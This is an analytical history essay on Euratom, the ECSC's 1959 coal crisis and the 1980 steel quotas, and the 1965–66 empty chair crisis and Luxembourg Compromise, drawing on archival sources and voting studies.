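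In November 1958 Euratom and the United States agreed to build American-type reactors with a total capacity of about a million kilowatts by the end of 1963. Euratom helped finance seven power stations, six of which used American designs. France complained that common money was promoting a foreign competitor, and the German government saw the contracts as disguised subsidies. In 1966 the Commission declared that neither type of reactor had a decisive advantage. Guzzetti thinks this neutrality neither helped governments decide nor improved the Commission's standing.

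Meanwhile oil had become plentiful and cheap, and nuclear power stations could not yet compete, so the urgency of 1957 disappeared. No one compared the fuels for the six countries as a whole, because the ECSC dealt with coal, the EEC with oil and Euratom with nuclear energy. The governments took their first timid steps towards a common energy policy only in the 1970s, although a neofunctionalist would expect this division to force them to adopt one.

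The Commission tried to avoid the dispute over reactors by developing one that no member state was building. The reactor, called Orgel, was to run on natural uranium, with heavy water to slow the neutrons and an organic liquid to carry away the heat. The project received 57 million units of account (a unit was worth one US dollar) in the research plan for 1963 to 1967, and most of the laboratories at Ispra in Italy, the largest site of the Joint Research Centre, worked on it. The Commission presented Orgel to industry in October 1965, but the companies had made their main investment decisions years earlier. When the Commission invited bids to design a prototype in 1967, only the consortium that had built Orgel's test reactor replied. The Council cancelled the project in June 1969.

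Orgel's fate suggests that Monnet was wrong to see the lack of vested interests as an advantage. Haas expected common authority to spread because firms, unions and parties would press for it. Euratom had little contact with the companies that would build power stations or the utilities that would buy them, so few people outside the governments had a reason to defend it. France's large state atomic agency was also already a vested interest in the field. After de Gaulle resigned in 1969, France adopted the American design too, but by then each large country was placing its orders with its own manufacturers.

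### Fair return

Unlike the High Authority, Euratom had no income from a levy and depended on national contributions, of which France and West Germany each paid 30 per cent and Italy 23. A levy would have raised little, because there was almost no nuclear output to tax.

The first five-year research budget, for 1958 to 1962, was 215 million units of account, less than a quarter of what the members were spending on the same kinds of research at home. The second was 425 million. Staff at the Joint Research Centre numbered 1,466 in 1961, and the Commission planned to reach 2,530 by the end of 1967. Gérard (1969), in *The European nuclear research crisis*, an article in a French federalist magazine, gives budgets in francs, from which one can work out the yearly amounts:

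| Period | Research budget per year, in million francs |
|---|---|
| 1958–62 | 215 |
| 1963–67 | 455 |
| 1969 | 120 from all six countries, plus 120 from the five without France |

Italy and the Benelux countries had joined to get a nuclear industry. When France and West Germany concentrated on their own programmes, the other members asked why they should pay for research that only French and German firms could exploit. They demanded a "fair return", meaning contracts and laboratories in their own countries worth about as much as they paid in. CVCE is only partly convincing when it blames this demand for the spread of the Joint Research Centre over Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany. The Commission had agreed on those sites by 1961, and it had chosen to take over existing national centres partly to save time and money.

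As costs rose, the Commission asked for another 50 million units of account, and the dispute reached the foreign ministers in May 1965. France accused Euratom of spreading its money across minor projects, while Italy and Benelux wanted American reactors built quickly. The Council added 5.5 million and required the Commission to get its spending approved each month, so no new project could start.

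Euratom lost its separate Commission in the merger of 1967, and the Council could not agree on a third five-year plan. In November 1968 the French research minister proposed a shorter list of tasks that would need only 35 to 40 per cent of the centres' staff. In the same week the Germans and the Dutch agreed to work with Britain, outside Euratom, to develop a new way of enriching uranium. The stopgap budget for 1969 followed in December. The governments did not adopt a new multi-year programme until February 1973.

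### Why inspection lasted

The Supply Agency never fully did its job. Uranium turned out to be abundant, governments did not accept the Agency's monopoly, and some of the supply and ownership clauses became, in Skogmar's phrase, "dead letters". But Euratom's inspectors kept checking operators' records, and the Commission kept accounts of each plant's stocks and compared the shipments one plant reported with the receipts another reported. The inspections eventually covered all civil plants in the Community, including Britain's after it joined in 1973.

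Some research also survived, mainly on nuclear fusion. Euratom had contracts with the main fusion laboratories of the six member states by the early 1960s, and in 1978 the Community set up the Joint European Torus, a large fusion experiment. Fusion was so far from commercial use that governments had little to lose by sharing it.

Inspection lasted partly because the treaty made it permanent, whereas each research programme needed a new unanimous vote. It was also cheap, and it did not require governments to choose a reactor or divide up contracts. Above all, governments needed inspection to get fuel. The United States wanted outside checks on the uranium it sold, and the Europeans did not want Americans looking into their plants and learning commercial secrets. They objected even more to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors might come from the Soviet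 bloc. In 1958 the American negotiators accepted Euratom's inspections in place of their own because they believed the Europeans would otherwise break off the talks.

*Euratom and the IAEA* (Krige, 2015) calls that concession, Euratom's right of "self-inspection", a burden on the IAEA for years. Ozga reports that Euratom did not let American officials compare its records with the material in the plants, and that by 1967 the officials had concluded they could not judge how well the system worked. Euratom and IAEA inspectors later worked side by side, and the IAEA dates their present partnership to a 1992 agreement. Euratom's inspections still mattered in 2019, when *The changing landscape of non-proliferation and the EU*, a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, concluded that leaving Euratom would reduce the checks on British plants.

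### Did it succeed at a narrower task?

Skogmar argues that, in the long run, Euratom served more to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons until it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to advance integration. It achieved the first aim. France could rely on inspections of every German nuclear plant while keeping inspectors out of its own weapons plants. The United States got a check on Germany that Germans could accept, because the same inspectors also visited French civil plants.

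This is a fair account of what France and the United States got out of Euratom, but Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands had joined to develop reactors and industry. The treaty's first article gives the Community the task of speeding the growth of nuclear industries. It is also unclear how much Euratom contributed to West German restraint. Bonn had already renounced making nuclear weapons, relied on American protection, and would probably have had to admit American inspectors if Euratom had not existed.

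## Why did governments refuse the High Authority emergency powers in 1959, and what became of it?

The fear of an energy shortage had helped to launch Euratom, but it was out of date within a year. By 1958 the six countries had more coal than they could sell. The High Authority asked for the emergency power that the treaty provided for a slump, and in May 1959 the Council of Ministers refused. Governments granted that power for steel in 1980, thirteen years after the High Authority was merged into the Commission.

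### The coal glut

Paul Finet, a Belgian trade unionist, became president of the High Authority in January 1958. That October he told the assembly now shared by the three communities that pithead coal stocks had risen from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million (Finet, 1958, *Discours de Paul Finet devant l'Assemblée parlementaire européenne*). By spring 1959, TIME reported, more than 14 million surplus tons lay in the Ruhr and 7 million in Belgium, and 20,000 miners had lost their jobs.

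Some of the causes were temporary. In a lecture to the Belgian Institute of Political Science, *Problèmes et avenir de l'industrie charbonnière* (1960), Finet mentioned a recession that began at the end of 1957, a run of mild winters, and unusually full rivers that let hydroelectric plants generate more electricity. But he thought the lasting causes mattered far more. Oil's share of the six countries' energy rose from 17.9 per cent in 1955 to 26.3 per cent in 1959, while the share of solid fuels, mostly coal, fell from 72.8 to 62.6 per cent. Railways were switching to electric and diesel engines, and power stations needed less coal to produce the same amount of electricity.

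Mines could not adjust to this quickly. A factory can slow down or stop for a few weeks, but Finet explained that nobody could close a coal mine temporarily. The mines kept digging, and unsold coal piled up.

American coal made things worse. It cost 550 Belgian francs a tonne, about $11 at the time, and in 1957 shipping it to Europe cost another $15 to $16. By 1959 the freight had dropped to $3.50. From Finet's figures one can work out roughly what a tonne of each kind of coal cost, leaving out unloading and transport within Europe:

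| Coal | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| Ruhr | $14.60 |
| French mines | $16.00 |
| Campine (northern Belgium) | $19.40 |
| Belgian average | $21.15 |
| American, with 1957 sea freight | $26.50 |
| American, with 1959 sea freight | $14.50 |

In two years American coal went from much more expensive than Belgian coal to about the same price as Ruhr coal. Coal imports from outside the Community rose from 13.9 million tonnes in 1954 to 31.6 million in 1958. West Germany bought 12.9 million tonnes of the 1958 total, while its own mines were running out of space to store their coal.

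Belgium suffered most because its coal was the most expensive. Wages made up 60 to 70 per cent of the cost, and an underground worker in the southern coalfields produced 1,239 kilos a shift, against 1,982 in the Ruhr and 2,474 in Lorraine. The Belgian seams were old and difficult, but Finet pointed out that miners in northern France produced 1,533 kilos a shift from almost identical seams, because France had reorganised the mines there since 1944. Belgium still had too many scattered pits.

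The treaty had given Belgium five years to deal with this, but Belgium had not used them well, and the transition period ended just as the coal market weakened. The High Authority calculated that if Belgium had steadily made the treaty's cuts of 3 per cent a year from 29 million tonnes, it would have been producing about 24.5 million by 1959. The German government reckoned that Belgium was still producing about 3 million tonnes more than it could sell.

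### What Article 58 required

The treaty had a procedure for a slump. In the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law website, Article 58 works like this:

1. Demand falls, and the High Authority concludes that the Community faces a "manifest crisis". It must also conclude that the milder methods in Article 57, such as working with governments to steady consumption, are not enough.
2. It consults a committee of producers, workers, and users and dealers.
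3. It asks the Council for its assent.
4. It sets production quotas for firms on an equitable basis, after studying the market with them. It can also charge firms a levy on output above a set level and use the money to support firms that produce less than planned.
5. It fines firms that break the rules, up to the value of the extra tonnage.

The High Authority could combine quotas with import limits under Article 74. If it failed to act, any government could raise the matter with the Council, which could, by unanimous vote, order it to set quotas. A government could also propose ending the quotas, which would then end unless a majority of the Council voted to keep them.

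Article 58 did not define a manifest crisis by any level of stocks, prices or unemployment, so ministers who didn't want quotas could say there was no crisis.

### The High Authority's proposals

The High Authority sent the Council its first detailed programme, *Programme d'action sur le marché charbonnier transmis par la Haute Autorité* (1959), on 18 April 1959. It proposed limiting each country's imports from outside the Community to a quarter more than it had bought in 1954, the one recent year in which imports had matched needs. For production, it gave every firm a reference level equal to the average of its output and its sales in 1958. A level based only on output would have rewarded mines that had merely added to their stocks, and one based only on sales would have immediately put miners who had been producing for stock out of work.

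Suppose a mine had produced 1.1 million tonnes in 1958 and sold 900,000. Its reference level would be 1 million. If it produced and sold 1.03 million the following year, it would pay $1 a tonne on the first 10,000 tonnes above the level, $2 on the next 10,000 and $3 on the last, or $60,000 in all. The rate would stop rising at $5 a tonne. The money would go to firms that stayed below their reference levels. Firms would also pay $5 a tonne on additions to their stocks beyond a small allowance.

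The governments didn't like the scheme, and the High Authority scaled it back. Its *Aide-mémoire de la Haute Autorité* (1959) of 2 May dropped individual quotas as long as producers kept to their own forecasts. It kept only a ceiling at 105 per cent of the reference level and a looser limit on new stocks, and it halved the length of the scheme to six months.

Two days later the ministers considered two further proposals. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French industry minister, who was chairing the Council, made one of them in a personal capacity. *Suggestions faites par Jean-Marcel Jeanneney* (1959) proposed that firms be free to produce and stockpile as they liked, provided that each country or coalfield stayed within 2 per cent of its forecast. The High Authority could fine any excess under Article 58, and governments would limit imports by whatever means they chose.

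The German representative objected to using Article 58 at all. His *Considérations formulées par le représentant allemand* (1959), published by the High Authority, argued that quotas would stop efficient mines from growing and delay the closure of bad ones. The High Authority itself admitted that Article 58 needed changing to allow quotas in only part of the common market, and the Germans thought it illogical to use the article before correcting it. They also pointed out that French and Dutch mines already expected to produce about what the High Authority proposed, and that German output in the first three months of 1959 was 1.8 million tonnes lower than a year before. They thought only Belgium needed special measures. It could sell 2 million more tonnes to Italy with subsidies, which they estimated would cost at most $20 million.

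The final plan, *Propositions de mise en oeuvre des articles 58, 74 et 95* (1959), followed on 11 May. It would have let mines add to their stocks freely, as Jeanneney had suggested, but it brought back a limit on what each firm could sell, with a fine of $5 a tonne for exceeding it. The High Authority therefore went into the decisive meeting proposing a sales limit, the measure France and West Germany objected to most.

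### The vote of 14 May 1959

The Council met behind closed doors in Strasbourg, for nearly seven hours in two sessions. Laybourn (1959), in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, reported the result for the French newspaper Le Monde. The following table sets the votes beside the High Authority's figures, in millions of tonnes:

| Country | Forecast output, 1959 | Imports from outside, 1958 | Proposed import limit, 1959 | Vote |
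|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 146.5 | 12.9 | 4.85 | Against |
| France | 58.3 | 4.9 | 2.78 | Against |
| Italy | 0.8 | 7.5 | 6.05 | Against |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 25.0 | 2.3 | 1.07 | Both for |
| Netherlands | 11.8 | 4.0 | 2.66 | For |

CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* says instead that all six governments opposed direct intervention and rejected the plan. Laybourn is more reliable because he was in Strasbourg and describes how Jeanneney had to ask Elvinger, the Luxembourg minister, several times before Elvinger turned a conditional yes into a firm one. Before the vote, TIME reported that Belgium was pushing the High Authority to act and that Luxembourg wanted to keep buying cheap American coal, which fits a Belgian yes and a hesitant Luxembourg one. Alter and Steinberg also describe a three-three split, but they took it from the same newspaper article.

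Three governments voted for the High Authority's request, but the voting rule also required the support of at least one of the big producers. A vote from either France or West Germany would have been enough, but Italy's vote would not have met that requirement.

Each of the three governments that voted no had its own reasons:

- West Germany feared a step towards a centrally controlled economy. Ludwig Erhard, its economics minister, preferred duties on foreign coal and taxes on competing fuels. On the High Authority's recommendation, Bonn already let in 5 million tonnes duty-free and charged 20 marks a tonne beyond that, so it had most of the protection it needed.
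- France wanted measures that could differ from country to country. According to TIME, the French hinted that they might disobey an order to cut output, because it would help Belgium by "exporting unemployment into France".
- Italy mined almost no coal and bought a lot of it abroad. It had nothing to gain from a limit on cheap imports.

Jeanneney gave the majority's reasons at his press conference. Most ministers thought the crisis was not general and would soon ease, and that quotas would hold firms back. He said a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual firms. He denied that the Council was taking away the High Authority's powers under Article 58, and said it had only refused to authorise "new powers" for a plan that was too *dirigiste*, meaning too close to state direction of the economy.

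That last argument is weak, because Article 58 covered most of what the High Authority wanted to do, including setting quotas for individual firms. Only the income support for miners and the aid for storing Belgian coal needed powers that the treaty did not provide. The German argument was better, because Article 58 suited a slump that hit everyone alike, and this one hit Belgium far harder than anywhere else.

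The High Authority's own figures support the Germans on this point. It expected the six countries to need 258 million tonnes in 1959. Their mines planned to produce 242 million, and the import limits would have allowed another 17 million, so supply would have roughly matched demand. With imports at the 1958 level, there would have been a surplus of about 16 million tonnes. Most of the correction would therefore have come from cutting imports, and the limits on firms would hardly have changed anything outside Belgium. But then France and West Germany refused a power that would have done them little harm in 1959, which suggests that they were more worried about the precedent.

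### Belgium and coal after the vote

Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the rest of the Community if the Council decided nothing. That evening the ministers agreed on a package for it:

- The High Authority would spend $5 million instead of $2 million on extra benefits for miners on short time, worth 20 per cent of their previous wages, until September.
- Belgian mines could lower their prices to compete with other coalfields, and the Belgian government could subsidise them for doing so.
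- The High Authority would pay part of the labour costs of closing pits gradually.
- The six governments would hold a conference on restructuring the Belgian mines within four months.

The Council did not approve further help with the cost of storing Belgian coal. The ministers were willing to let the High Authority pay out money and supervise Belgian prices, but not to let it tell French or German firms how much to sell.

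Alain Poher, who led the Christian Democrats in the assembly, said that the state of the coal market could endanger the European Communities. It didn't, but the common market in coal shrank, because at the end of 1959 the High Authority itself allowed Belgium to restrict its coal trade with its partners. On 14 March 1960, according to CVCE, workers from Belgium's industrial regions marched against mine closures.

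Jeanneney's forecast was wrong. By early 1960 the Community's steelworks were breaking production records, yet 46 million tonnes of coal and coke were in stock. Belgium held 7.7 million tonnes of this, or 75 days of output. Buyers had switched to other fuels and did not come back when the economy recovered.

Quotas would not necessarily have saved the mines. Finet, who had asked for import limits in 1959, said in 1960 that tariffs, quotas and licences on foreign coal were no solution, since they would make energy more expensive for Belgian manufacturers. A six-month scheme could have spread the closures more evenly and given miners more time, but it could not have made southern Belgium's coal competitive.

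Alter and Steinberg call the vote "in some ways" the death knell of the ECSC. The High Authority had already weakened, because several senior officials had left for the new commissions in Brussels and its members were divided. After 1959 it proposed a common energy policy but had no means of carrying it out.

The High Authority did still act on steel imports. When cheap steel from Eastern Europe pushed prices down in the early 1960s, the governments could not agree on a common tariff. In January 1964 the High Authority issued recommendations that bound them to a minimum duty of about 9 per cent, the level Italy wanted. It could do this because it did not first need the approval of a majority of ministers. The French government complained about the supranational method.

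### One Commission under three treaties

By 1965 the six countries had three executives, and their governments thought one was enough. They signed the Merger Treaty on 8 April that year, and it took effect on 1 July 1967, delayed partly by a French boycott of the Council. Gaston Thorn, a Luxembourg politician who would later lead the merged Commission during the steel crisis, told the European Parliament in *Report on the Thirteenth General Report on the Activities of the E.C.S.C* that it was probably discussing a full year of the High Authority's work for the last time.

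The Merger Treaty replaced the High Authority, the EEC Commission and the Euratom Commission with a single Commission, and the three councils with a single Council. It left the three founding treaties in force, so the new institutions' powers still depended on which treaty covered a product. Under the Treaty of Paris, the Commission could respond to a collapse in steel prices by setting minimum prices itself after consulting the Council. The EEC treaty gave it no such power over cement or aluminium, so it would have had to propose a law to the Council.

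As the merger approached, the High Authority published a document that became known as the ECSC's last will and testament. Governments replied that the ECSC was important but kept rejecting most of its plans for steel. The large countries each modernised their own steel industries with their own money. Demand boomed from 1968, and by 1974 these countries' governments had encouraged their firms to build far more capacity than Europe would soon need.

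### The steel crisis

In 1974 energy prices rose and steel consumption fell, while developing countries were opening their own steelworks. In the first year of the crisis, steel prices inside the Community fell by 40 per cent and export prices by half.

Steelmakers kept producing at a loss because stopping would have cost them more. Suppose a tonne of steel costs $300 to make, of which $180 goes on loans, plant and workers that the firm must pay for anyway, and $120 on ore and energy. If the price falls to $200, the firm loses $100 on every tonne it makes, but it would lose $180 on every tonne it didn't make. So it and its competitors keep producing, which pushes the price down further. No government could stop this alone, because if it made its own firms cut back, foreign firms would take their customers.

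In 1975 France asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis, although its minister had said in 1959 that no supranational authority should limit the output of individual firms. The other governments refused. West Germany still opposed strong intervention, and many people expected demand to recover.

The Commission began with voluntary measures. In December 1976 it announced a common steel policy, which the European Commission's *EEC Commission Decision no. 962/77/ECSC* (1977) summarises in an editorial note. The Commission would monitor supply and demand, discourage investment where it expected too much capacity, and direct its loans accordingly. It also recommended prices. The steel companies formed an association, Eurofer, and the Commission negotiated with it over how much each company would produce. In May 1977 the Commission set compulsory minimum prices for concrete reinforcing bars.

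Étienne Davignon, the Belgian commissioner for industry, extended this system from 1977 with import barriers and aid for firms that gave up capacity. Small, efficient mills around Brescia in northern Italy refused to join, and some French and German firms secretly gave discounts or delivered more than they had agreed. The Commission fined about twenty firms in 1978 and 1979 for breaking the price rules. In 1980 the United States accused European firms of dumping, meaning selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Exports to America fell, another price war broke out in Europe, and the Commission asked the Council to let it use Article 58.

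This time the Council agreed. Alter and Steinberg date the vote to 1981, but official records show that it took place in autumn 1980. A British minister told the Commons that the Council had agreed in principle on 30 October 1980 to quotas for most steel (Hansard, 1980). The Commission issued Decision 2794/80 the next day. Hansard (1983) also lists the firms that the Commission fined for exceeding their quotas, including two that did so in the last quarter of 1980.

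The quotas covered about 80 per cent of steel products. To check compliance, the European Commission issued a separate decision requiring firms to keep standard records, including daily output for each shift and product, stock movements, and electricity and gas bills. Inspectors could compare these records with the tonnage a firm reported.

### Why governments agreed in 1980

Alter and Steinberg give four reasons why the vote went differently in 1980. By then nobody expected demand to return to its level before 1974, so governments agreed that Europe had to close steelworks for good, whereas in 1959 most ministers had expected coal to recover. Governments had also spent six years trying national rescues, which were expensive and failed. They were glad to let unelected officials in Brussels take the blame for closures. Finally, they had to negotiate with Washington together in any case because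 of the American dumping complaints.

A bargain also helped win over West Germany, the only government against compulsory quotas. In return, the other governments accepted rules to phase out subsidies to steel firms, which the West German government valued because German steelmakers got less aid than their rivals. In 1959 the High Authority had offered France and West Germany nothing comparable.

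The fourth reason, and the most interesting for anyone designing an international body, is that the Treaty of Paris would expire in 2002. A government that hands over a strong power usually has to worry that officials will hold on to it, extend it through precedents and court cases, and be hard to stop later. If the treaty has an end date, the government knows the latest date by which the power will lapse. Alter and Steinberg therefore suggest that governments gave the Commission extraordinary powers partly because those powers would expire with the treaty.

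The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, as no minister is quoted giving this reason. The treaty still had almost 22 years to run in 1980, a long time for a government that feared losing control. In 1959 the High Authority had offered to limit its scheme to six months, but France and West Germany still refused. Governments also had a safeguard before the treaty expired, because Article 58 let any of them propose ending the quotas, which would then continue only with majority support.

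An end date probably makes delegation easier for governments that already want it, but it did little to persuade unwilling ones. The other three reasons explain why governments wanted to delegate in 1980.

### The end of the treaty

The quotas helped Europe close many of its large integrated steelworks, which make steel from ore, but firms and governments obeyed them only partly. While the Community was writing rules against subsidies, France nationalised its steel industry to rescue it, and Italy gave large amounts of aid to its state-owned firms. The economist Kent Jones, whom Alter and Steinberg cite, thought firms stopped cheating on prices only when rising input costs brought the prices they wanted to charge into line with the official ones.

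Some of what happened in these years matched Haas's account. Steel producers and unions now had associations that bargained with the Commission over prices and output, and many observers expected this to lead to more common industrial policy, but most of the intervention ended in 1986. When steel went into another recession in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked the Commission to step in again, and the governments refused. Britain, France and West Germany had all moved towards freer markets by then. The strong powers fell out of use for lack of support long before the treaty expired, so nobody found out whether the end date would have been needed to remove them.

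In March 1991 the Commission announced that it would let the treaty expire on schedule and move coal and steel under the general rules of the common market. Governments, tired of paying for steel, readily agreed. By 1994 the ECSC had stopped lending to industry for investment, and its remaining income went mostly to research. The treaty expired on 23 July 2002, and its leftover assets went into a research fund for coal and steel that the EU took over.

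## How did governments keep a national veto in 1965 and 1966?

The coal quotas of 1959 failed because the Treaty of Paris required the ministers' consent. The EEC treaty also gave ministers the final word, but it set dates after which a majority of them could outvote the rest on many subjects. The last of these dates was 1 January 1966. Six months earlier, France stopped sending ministers to the Council. It returned after the six governments agreed on a text known as the Luxembourg Compromise. Many politicians and historians came to treat it as a national veto, although its wording doesn't create one.

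### Votes and farm money

CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* gives the weights for majority voting. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. If France alone opposed a proposal, the other five could pass it with 13 votes. Even with Luxembourg's support, France would lose by 12 to 5. To block a proposal, France needed Belgium, the Netherlands, West Germany or Italy to oppose it too.

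France worried most about farming. It had persuaded its partners to accept the common agricultural policy with great difficulty, and a majority vote might now undo it.

The policy was worth a lot of money to a country with food surpluses. Suppose wheat sells for 100 francs a sack inside the Community and 60 on the world market. A French exporter needs a refund of 40 francs a sack to sell abroad without a loss. In 1964/65 a common farm fund paid half of such costs, or 20 francs, and the French treasury paid the rest. But the fund's rules covered only three years and ran out in mid-1965.

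West Germany had already made its main concession in December 1964, when the six agreed on a common cereal price from July 1967, with compensation for German, Italian and Luxembourg farmers. They reached this agreement in the second of two negotiations that Germond (2010) calls agricultural marathons. At the same meeting, the ministers asked the Commission to propose new rules for the fund by 1 April 1965.

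### Hallstein's package

Walter Hallstein, who had represented West Germany at Messina, was now president of the EEC Commission. His Commission answered a day early with a much bigger plan than the ministers had asked for, the EEC Commission's *Commission proposals concerning the financing of the CAP* (1965). It had three main parts:

- The fund would pay four-sixths of eligible farm costs in 1965/66, five-sixths in 1966/67 and everything from 1 July 1967. In the wheat example, its share of the refund would rise to about 27 francs, then 33, then 40.
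- The Community would gradually take over the customs duties and farm levies that members collected on imports from outside, and would receive all of them from 1972.
- The European Parliament would get more power over the budget.

The Commission presented each part as a consequence of the one before. It also wanted to abolish all remaining duties between members on 1 July 1967. After that, an American machine bound for a buyer in Germany might enter through Rotterdam, and the duty on it would go to the Dutch treasury. The Commission argued that a country should not keep the duty just because it had the best port, so the money should go to the Community. It also argued that because national parliaments would no longer control this money, the European Parliament should control it.

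The proposed budget procedure would also have strengthened the Commission. If the Parliament changed the Council's draft budget, the change would stand unless five of the six governments voted within 20 days to alter it. Four governments would be enough if the Commission agreed with them. For example, if the Parliament added money for retraining farm workers and four governments objected, they could remove it only with the Commission's agreement.

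This was a clear attempt at cultivated spillover. The Commission used a practical problem in one field to justify common authority in others, and it offered several governments something they wanted. France would get its farm money, and West German industry would get free trade sooner. The Netherlands, which had suggested changes to the budget procedure in 1963 and 1964, would get a stronger Parliament. The Commission would get a bigger budget to manage and more influence over it. According to White, in *Theory Guiding Practice*, neofunctionalism had become somewhat dominant among academics by the early to mid-1960s, and Hallstein's plan closely matched the theory.

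France objected to only part of the plan. CVCE's *Financing the CAP* (1997) notes that France had fought for the farm fund to have its own revenue, but only after 1970. Charles de Gaulle opposed the new powers for the Parliament and the Commission, and he complained that Hallstein had not consulted governments before drafting the plan. Robert Marjolin, a French member of the Commission, also dissented. Hallstein was betting that France wanted the farm money badly enough to accept the rest of the plan.

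### The empty chair

The ministers met in Brussels on 30 June 1965, the last day of France's Council presidency. CVCE's *The empty chair crisis* lists Edgard Pisani, the agriculture minister, and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the finance minister, as France's representatives on farm finance. Maurice Couve de Murville, the foreign minister, rejected any compromise, and the talks collapsed during the night. On 1 July France announced that it would stay away from the Council until its demands were met, and it recalled its permanent representative, Jean-Marc Boegner.

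The boycott lasted about six months, but France did not want the Community to stop working altogether. On 1 October the secretariat that coordinated European business for the French prime minister listed the Community decisions that could not wait. Golub and Ovádek (2024) report in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* that the Community adopted significantly fewer laws during the boycott, but that the boycott had no obvious lasting effect on the rate of adoption.

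The other five governments stayed together and did not offer to rewrite the treaty. Their foreign ministers met without France on 26 July. In October they issued a statement that reaffirmed the treaties and the common institutions and invited France to return to its seat. They met again on 30 November to discuss the political side of the crisis.

At a press conference on 9 September, de Gaulle made clear that farm finance was only part of the quarrel. Golub and Ovádek say the coming spread of majority voting was arguably his overriding concern. That would explain why he kept up the boycott after the deadline for the farm fund passed, although French farmers were among those with most to lose.

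De Gaulle won only about 45 per cent in the presidential election of 5 December, which forced him into a run-off. He defended the boycott in a broadcast interview on 14 December, and five days later he beat François Mitterrand with about 55 per cent. *Spanning the River*, a history of the crisis, describes that election and the West German one in September as decisive in the settlement. This is plausible, because the talks resumed within a month of the run-off and farmers had been among de Gaulle's critics. But CVCE also mentions France's growing isolation and the cost to its economy. France had little to threaten its partners with, because leaving the EEC would have meant giving up the farm policy it was trying to protect.

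### What the six agreed in Luxembourg

The foreign ministers met in Luxembourg on 17 and 18 January 1966 and again on 28 and 29 January. Pierre Werner, the prime minister of Luxembourg, chaired the meetings. His delegation kept a working paper that ministers revised in pairs, first Schröder of West Germany with Luns of the Netherlands, then Colombo of Italy with Spaak of Belgium. On 19 January Werner summed up the problem as "Some fear a vote, others fear a veto", the line that opens Deschamps's *More than ‘honest brokers’?*.

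The agreement on voting has four short clauses, which Hansard (1974) reproduces in full:

1. **All six promise to look for agreement.** This clause covers decisions that the treaty allows by majority vote on a Commission proposal, when "very important interests" of one or more countries are at stake. The ministers "will endeavour, within a reasonable time" to find a solution that everyone can adopt. They promise to try, and only for a while.
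2. **France states its own view.** The French delegation considers that, in such cases, discussion must continue until everyone agrees. This would amount to a veto, but only France signs up to it.
3. **They disagree about what comes next.** The six delegations note that they have different views on what to do if they fail to reach complete agreement.
4. **They go back to work anyway.** The disagreement does not prevent the Community from resuming its normal procedure.

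Suppose five governments want to cut the price of wheat and France says that a very important interest is at stake. Under the first clause, everyone keeps talking for a reasonable time. If that fails, the five believe they can hold a vote, which they would win by 13 to 4, but France believes they can't. Nobody defined a very important interest or named a judge to decide what counted as one, so each government could decide for itself.

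According to CVCE's summary, negotiations have to continue until everyone accepts a compromise, but this attributes the French view to all six governments. Britain inherited the arrangement when it joined in 1973, and its government told Parliament in 1974 that the arrangement was a "practical understanding" that changed no article of the treaties.

The ministers also proposed to settle by common consent the farm issues left open before the boycott, including the financial regulation, the market rules for sugar, oils and fats, and the common prices for milk, beef, rice and olive oil. The other governments therefore could not outvote France on most of the decisions that had worried French farmers in 1965.

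In the other half of the deal, the ministers wanted the Commission to contact governments before adopting particularly important proposals (EEC Council, *Council press release on the arrangements for cooperation*, 1966). De Gaulle had complained that Hallstein did not do this. He was satisfied with the deal, and said on 21 February that the six had openly abandoned the myth that anyone but the states could be responsible for organising Europe's economy.

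France's five partners could say that they had kept the treaty intact, but the Commission fared worse. When the three executives merged in 1967, Hallstein did not become president of the new Commission, just as Étienne Hirsch had lost his place at Euratom after resisting de Gaulle. Much of Hallstein's plan still survived, on a timetable that governments chose. In 1970, the year after de Gaulle resigned, they agreed to give the Community its own revenue and the Parliament limited budget powers.

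### Did the compromise slow decisions down?

Most historians say the Luxembourg Compromise gave governments a national veto in practice. According to CVCE, governments used it to make unanimity the normal procedure, sometimes on minor issues, and the risk of a blockage limited what the Commission could propose. *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, describes a "veto culture" that lasted two decades. Governments rarely had to invoke the compromise formally, perhaps ten times in fifteen years by one estimate that Golub and Ovádek quote.

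The number of actual votes is uncertain. A Belgian diplomat put it at six to ten from 1966 to 1974. A senior Council lawyer remembered a few isolated votes a year, rising to about ten in 1980. But Commission reports described majority voting as standard practice by 1977. Counting votes also misses part of the effect of majority voting, since a minister who expects to lose may give way before anyone calls a vote.

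The political scientist Jonathan Golub therefore measured speed instead. If every country had a veto, proposals that the treaty put under majority voting should have taken as long as those that needed unanimity. Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) analysed 1,141 proposals for directives, which are laws that set an aim and leave governments to choose the means. Between 1974 and 1979, proposals under majority voting took 74 per cent less time on average than those that needed unanimity. The median time to adoption also fell, from 1,177 days for proposals made in 1974 to 236 for those made in 1978. It rose again from 1979, which Golub links to Margaret Thatcher's arrival and her fight over Britain's payments to the Community budget.

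Golub later found serious flaws in four earlier studies that used similar statistics, but the pattern has held up in his newer work. He and Ovádek studied 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976, including other kinds of law. Majority voting applied to about 70 per cent of them. Among proposals that had been waiting for three months, those under majority voting were adopted at a rate about 70 per cent higher than those that needed unanimity. In December 1974 the heads of government announced that they would stop requiring unanimous consent for every decision, but nothing measurable changed. Golub and Ovádek conclude that governments had little such practice to give up, and they cite a Commission analysis from that year which found only five proposals improperly blocked by a threatened veto.

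These results show that majority voting still had some practical effect in the 1970s. They are weaker evidence that the compromise did no harm. Both datasets start years after 1966, so they can't be used to compare the speed of decisions before and after the compromise. The treaty may also have required unanimity on harder subjects, which would have taken longer anyway. Neither study could count the proposals that the Commission never made because it expected someone to block them. Golub acknowledged that decisions might have been even faster without the compromise.

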